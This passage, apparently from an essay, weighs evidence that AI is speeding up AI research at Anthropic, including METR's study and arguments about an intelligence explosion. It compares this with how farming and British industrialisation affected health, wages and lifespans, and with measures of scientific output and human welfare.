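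These replies weaken Naam's comparison more than his practical point. An agent that succeeds at 46% of its tasks has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of finishing ten in a row. It can retry a failed task, but only if the failure is detected, and checking is hardest in the kinds of work where METR found the models weakest.

### Is the loop strong enough?

In his September essay, Naam also estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model of this, each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce *g* more units. If *g* is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last, and the total is 1 + *g* + *g*² + ... = 1/(1 − *g*). A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a *g* of 0.1 to 0.2, which makes progress 11% to 25% faster than it would be without the loop.

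METR's November figures are hard to reconcile with Naam's view, though Naam wrote before METR's study and had little data from Anthropic. If AI's help explains the whole speed-up at Anthropic, doubled progress implies a *g* of 0.5, and even the low estimate of 1.3 times implies 0.23. But a *g* of 0.5 is only half of what a runaway loop needs, so a company can make progress twice as fast with AI's help without being in an intelligence explosion.

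The dispute is then about whether *g* is rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI's contribution must already be much larger than the doubling suggests. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
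2. Better algorithms need both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace depends on the square root of the amount of research labour, so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her result. Such reports can be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The second step also depends on the guess that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for 30% instead of half, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take 21 times the labour, far above the staff's figure of about 12.

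Cotra's third step could end with progress either speeding up further or slowing down. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old speed. If it grows faster than that, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If it grows more slowly, progress falls back towards the old rate. Telling which is more likely requires a record of how much AI's help has grown each month, but Anthropic has removed much of the relevant evidence from METR's report. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion said the report "is missing too much", and Mother Jones quotes Cotra agreeing that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

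## When a curve rose, did life get better?

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but its evidence is mostly test scores, which don't show whether anyone is better off. Two earlier accelerations, in farming and in industry, lasted long enough for historians to compare them with changes in people's bodies, wages and lifespans. Both curves rose well before most people's lives clearly improved. Early farmers seem to have been less healthy than the foragers before them, in many places for thousands of years. Industrialisation did little for most British workers at first, but industrial societies later had the largest fall in child deaths on record.

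### Farming

In the estimates Kremer collected, world population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to between 170 and 300 million in the year 1. Farming made most of this growth possible. Skeletons give a rough idea of how farming affected health, because children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults.

*Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines 407 adult skeletons from central and southeastern Europe, from the last foragers to early medieval farmers. The first farmers were shorter and lighter than the foragers, and later farmers gradually regained the lost height over about 6,000 years. The sample is large for archaeology, but it spans almost 8,000 years, so it averages only about fifty people per thousand years.

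Since the 1980s, researchers have found the same decline in many other regions. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, which reviews their work, also mentions populations whose height stayed the same or rose a little. It attributes the usual decline to food and disease. Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, risked famine when a harvest failed, and lived in permanent settlements where infections spread easily.

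Height depends on genes as well as health, so shorter skeletons don't prove worse health. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* predicted the heights of ancient Europeans from their DNA. Foragers were genetically tall, and predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Early European farmers were largely descended from migrants from Anatolia, so some of the difference came from ancestry rather than way of life. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by comparing bones and DNA from the same 167 people. After allowing for genes, early farmers were still about 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. This is fairly good evidence that farming stunted growth, though with so few people the result is only just statistically significant.

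The smaller bodies may also reflect a trade-off. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that early farmers around the Mediterranean put energy into fighting infections or having more children instead of growing. Settled mothers had children closer together. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* describes the same change in India, where defects in tooth enamel show that illness or hunger interrupted children's growth. But an illness leaves a defect only if the child survives it, so more defects could mean more illness or more survivors.

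If the trade-off explanation is right, population rose partly for the same reason that people became smaller. In that case, early farming was a decline in many places if judged by average health, but an enormous gain if judged by how many people got to live. If a population grows fiftyfold and each person is 10% worse off, total welfare is 45 times as high but average welfare is 10% lower, and philosophers disagree about which matters.

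### Industry

The economic historian Robert Allen named the first decades of British industrialisation "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. In the first half of the nineteenth century, wages stagnated while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled (Allen, 2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12% (figures quoted in Conversable Economist, 2019). If both figures are adjusted for prices in the same way, workers' share of income fell by 23%, for example from 60% to 46%. After the middle of the century, wages grew in line with productivity.

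In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, or about 0.2% a year. Newer estimates of British output make the gap between wages and productivity much smaller, though wages still lag. According to Econlib, historians now disagree about when industrialisation made people better off, rather than whether it did. Pessimists see no marked improvement before the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, if not earlier.

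Army recruits born around 1850 were shorter than those born in the 1820s, which suggests that health got worse for a time. The economists Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Timothy Mroz object that the army relied on volunteers. When civilian wages rose, tall and healthy men had better options, so recruits could have become shorter even if the population didn't.

The evidence on deaths is harder to explain away. William Farr, who compiled England's first official life tables, calculated that a child born in 1841 could expect to live 45 years in Surrey but only 26 in Liverpool. The next table gives rounded figures for all of England and Wales.

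| Year | Life expectancy at birth | Deaths before age one, per 1,000 births |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1841 | 41 | about 150 |
| 1900 | 46 | 154 |
| 1950 | 69 | 30 |
| 2022 | 81 | 4 |

Output per person roughly doubled between 1841 and 1900, yet babies were as likely to die at the end as at the start. Infant mortality then fell by 80% in fifty years, as towns supplied cleaner water and milk, families became smaller and better fed, and doctors gained vaccines and antibiotics. Worldwide, about two in five children died before age five in 1800, compared with fewer than one in 25 now.

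The rise in child survival is the strongest evidence that growth brought progress, since almost any standard counts it as an improvement. It is less clear how much growth contributed to it. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the increase came from measures that poor countries could also adopt, such as vaccination and malaria control. But industrial societies had paid for much of the research behind these measures, so growth probably contributed more than Preston's figure for income alone suggests.

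### What output per person leaves out

A graph of output per person would not show that a child in Liverpool could expect to live 19 years less than one in Surrey. It also leaves out leisure and how evenly people share what they produce. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combined these into one measure. They imagined someone who will live the life of a random person in a country, without knowing whose. In a simplified form, that person's expected welfare over a lifetime is

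welfare = *e* × (*u* + log *c* + *v* − σ²/2)

Here *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption and *v* is the value of leisure. The constant *u* sets how much a year of life is worth, and σ (sigma) measures inequality in consumption. Inequality lowers welfare because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has a lot. To compare a country with the United States, Jones and Klenow ask how far US consumption would have to fall before this person no longer minded which of the two they were born in.

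Suppose people in country B consume 70% as much as people in country A, but live 82 years instead of 78 and have less inequality (a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.7). Leisure is the same in both. If *u* is 5 and consumption in A is set to 1, the longer lives raise B from 70% of A's welfare to 88%, and the lower inequality raises it to just over 99%.

A country's income and its welfare can differ substantially. In the version of their paper that Jones and Klenow published in 2016, French income per person was 67% of the American level, but French welfare was 92%. French people lived longer, worked less and had more equal incomes. Russian income was 37% of the American level, but Russian welfare was only 21%, largely because so many Russians died early. The American Economic Association notes that people have long criticized output as an incomplete measure, and mentions a famous speech by Robert F.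 Kennedy.

Output is still a useful guide, because across countries it is closely correlated with this measure of welfare. *Beyond GDP?* also estimates that longer lives have added more than a percentage point a year to the growth of welfare in much of the world. Output per person may therefore understate progress in recent decades, although it overstated progress in industrial Liverpool. The welfare measure leaves out pollution, political freedom and illness that doesn't kill. Its results also depend on *u*, because differences in life expectancy matter more when a year of life is worth more.

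### From AI activity to faster progress

In AI, activity, capability, research results and benefit are different things, though people often treat them as one. A company's programmers may write more code with AI, which is activity, and its next model may complete longer tasks, which is capability. Neither means that anyone has made a discovery or become healthier or richer as a result.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. For example, if coding accounts for 40% of a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.4, or 2.3 times as much output. All of Kwa's models imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher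 achieves, assuming the new code is as good as the old and no wordier.

Saving time is also different from producing something valuable. METR (2026) asked people about both in a survey on AI use, and expects the speed figures to overstate value. Someone who can make a chart in two minutes instead of an hour may make ten charts that nobody needs. But speed figures can also leave out valuable work that was impossible before.

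Software users don't seem to have gained much yet. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, sees a lot more code but few signs of better software or happier customers. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, thinks we should expect the same in AI research. He and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had already written *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), and in September 2026 he applied the same reasoning to a chart from Anthropic.

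The chart shows how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by its model Claude. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does at least a large part of the task in more than 90% of the work, including the 26% it leads. It does none of the work fully on its own.

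Narayanan argues that delegating tasks is a long way from an intelligence explosion. People can delegate a task without automating it, automate every task without automating the whole process, and automate the process without speeding up progress. He expects AI to take over anything people can specify clearly. People would then do the work between the tasks, such as deciding what to try next, and would remain the bottleneck. If Claude's 26% were a share of hours, and Claude did it instantly, a 100-hour project would still take 74 hours, which is only 1.35 times as fast.

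He also thinks researchers can each produce more while science as a whole progresses more slowly. *Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) calls this the production-progress paradox. Output began to outpace progress before most scientists used AI, because universities reward publishing many papers. AI makes papers easier to write, and if everyone consults the same few models, their ideas may become more alike. Narayanan adds that institutions tend to pursue output because increases in it are visible immediately, while progress often becomes clear only in retrospect. His claim that science has slowed is less secure, since it depends partly on whether we count discoveries in total or per researcher.

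METR's study of Anthropic, published after his note, is the best evidence against him. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up in the company's benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI. So delegation seems to have sped up progress in capability in at least one company.

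Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had doubts about how far the finding extends. The speed-up may hold only for well-specified tasks, or may look too large because Anthropic's earlier progress was better than its records suggest. Narayanan's distinction also still applies, because a model that scores higher on tests may not help anyone outside the company.

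### More papers and untested ideas

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, trained a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI. Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other papers did, and led to 22% less engagement between scientists. These papers clustered in fields that already had plenty of data.

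Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the comparison doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage among scientists with similar early careers, which makes prior differences less likely to be the whole explanation. Most of their data predates today's language models.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much less change in the period since those models appeared. The study analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers published from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. Vocabulary had shifted, with "delve" peaking in 2024 and then declining, but most trends from before 2023 continued. Biomedical papers seemed to be getting more alike, but no longer did once Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about things like licences and authors' roles. Computer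 science was narrowing, but this had begun well before 2022.

This is good evidence against the fear that AI has already made science uniform. It can't show whether scientists are discovering more, because a paper that reports a cure and a paper with a trivial result can have similar structure and vocabulary. Good prose no longer helps readers tell them apart. In papers written without AI, more complex writing goes with a better chance of publication, but *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it goes with a worse chance in papers written with AI.

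One study seemed to measure discoveries directly. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, reported that AI had helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) now carries a note that MIT has no confidence in the data or the research.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, provides the most detailed recent evidence. The 637 American and British scientists surveyed said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of this time on more research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. For about 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time,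 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced.

These are the estimates of the scientists themselves, who were recruited through online panels that may have attracted frequent users of AI. Google also sells AI to scientists, but that gives it little reason to exaggerate a backlog.

A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow without leading to more discoveries. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 12 hypotheses a year and can test 10, and one of those 10 turns out to be right. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to 24, the backlog grows by 14 a year instead of two, and the laboratory still makes one discovery. If AI instead helps the laboratory choose better hypotheses to test, so that one in five is right, it makes two discoveries with the same number of experiments.

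Google DeepMind describes a case where AI might have helped in this way. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Before publishing the answer, Penadés gave the problem to an AI system called Co-Scientist, which ranked the same answer first of five within two days. He thought it would have saved his team years. But they could tell the answer was correct only because they had already done the experiments.

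### Results that help people

The gain is clearest in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally ran to 17.4 million lines, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If progress means solving problems that people cared about and couldn't solve, the proof is major progress. It hasn't made anyone healthier or richer so far, but mathematicians didn't want it for that reason.

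AI has also improved some forecasts. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a Google system wrote 14 models that predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the official American forecast, which combines the work of many expert teams. Better predictions could help hospitals arrange beds and staff in time, but they bring no benefit until hospitals use them.

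The same article describes a cancer drug that Co-Scientist suggested for treating liver scarring. In small clumps of lab-grown liver tissue, the drug reduced one kind of cell change linked to scarring by 91%, but many drugs that work in lab-grown tissue later fail in people.

In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists used AI to help read the scans of half the women. They found 338 cancers in this group, compared with 262 in the other, and had 44% less reading to do. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so the 2026 follow-up, which counted cancers that appeared between screenings, is more informative. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that radiologists could do less reading without missing more of the dangerous cancers. Nobody yet knows whether screening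 with AI will reduce deaths.

### A rising curve that nobody calls progress

More capable AI is also better at attacking computers. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacks that AI agents carried out in 2026. Suppose criminals use AI to break into 100 computer systems in January, and the monthly number doubles every four months. By the following January, it reaches 800.

These break-ins would form a straight line on a log scale, much like a chart of AI capability. An attacker who breaks into twice as many systems has become more productive in the same sense as a programmer who doubles their output, but only the attacker would call the result progress.

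### How long improvement takes to show

The measures that respond fastest to AI are the furthest from human welfare. The delays in this table are rough.

| Measure | What it tracks | How soon it can respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours saved, code written | Activity | Days or weeks |
| Benchmark scores, time horizons | Capability | Weeks |
| Computer-checked proofs | Research results in mathematics | Days to months |
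| Experiments that other laboratories repeat | Research results in other sciences | 1 to 5 years |
| Share of new drugs that pass mid-stage trials | Early evidence of medical benefit | About 5 years |
| Typical workers' wages and leisure | Benefit | Years, or decades in industrial Britain |
| Deaths from a disease | Benefit | Often 10 years or more for a new drug |
| Adult height | Health in childhood | About 20 years |

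A drug that AI helped to discover this year can't affect life expectancy in 2026, so a flat line now isn't evidence that AI has failed to improve health. Harm can appear much sooner, because an attacker can use a new model on the day of its release, while a drug company has to spend years on trials. So a count of harms and benefits in the first few years will tend to make AI look worse than a later count would.

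Drug trials may be the most useful measure for the next few years. About three in ten drugs pass phase 2, when researchers first test whether a drug works in a substantial number of patients. If AI is helping scientists choose better drugs, and not just more of them, that share should be clearly higher by the early 2030s.
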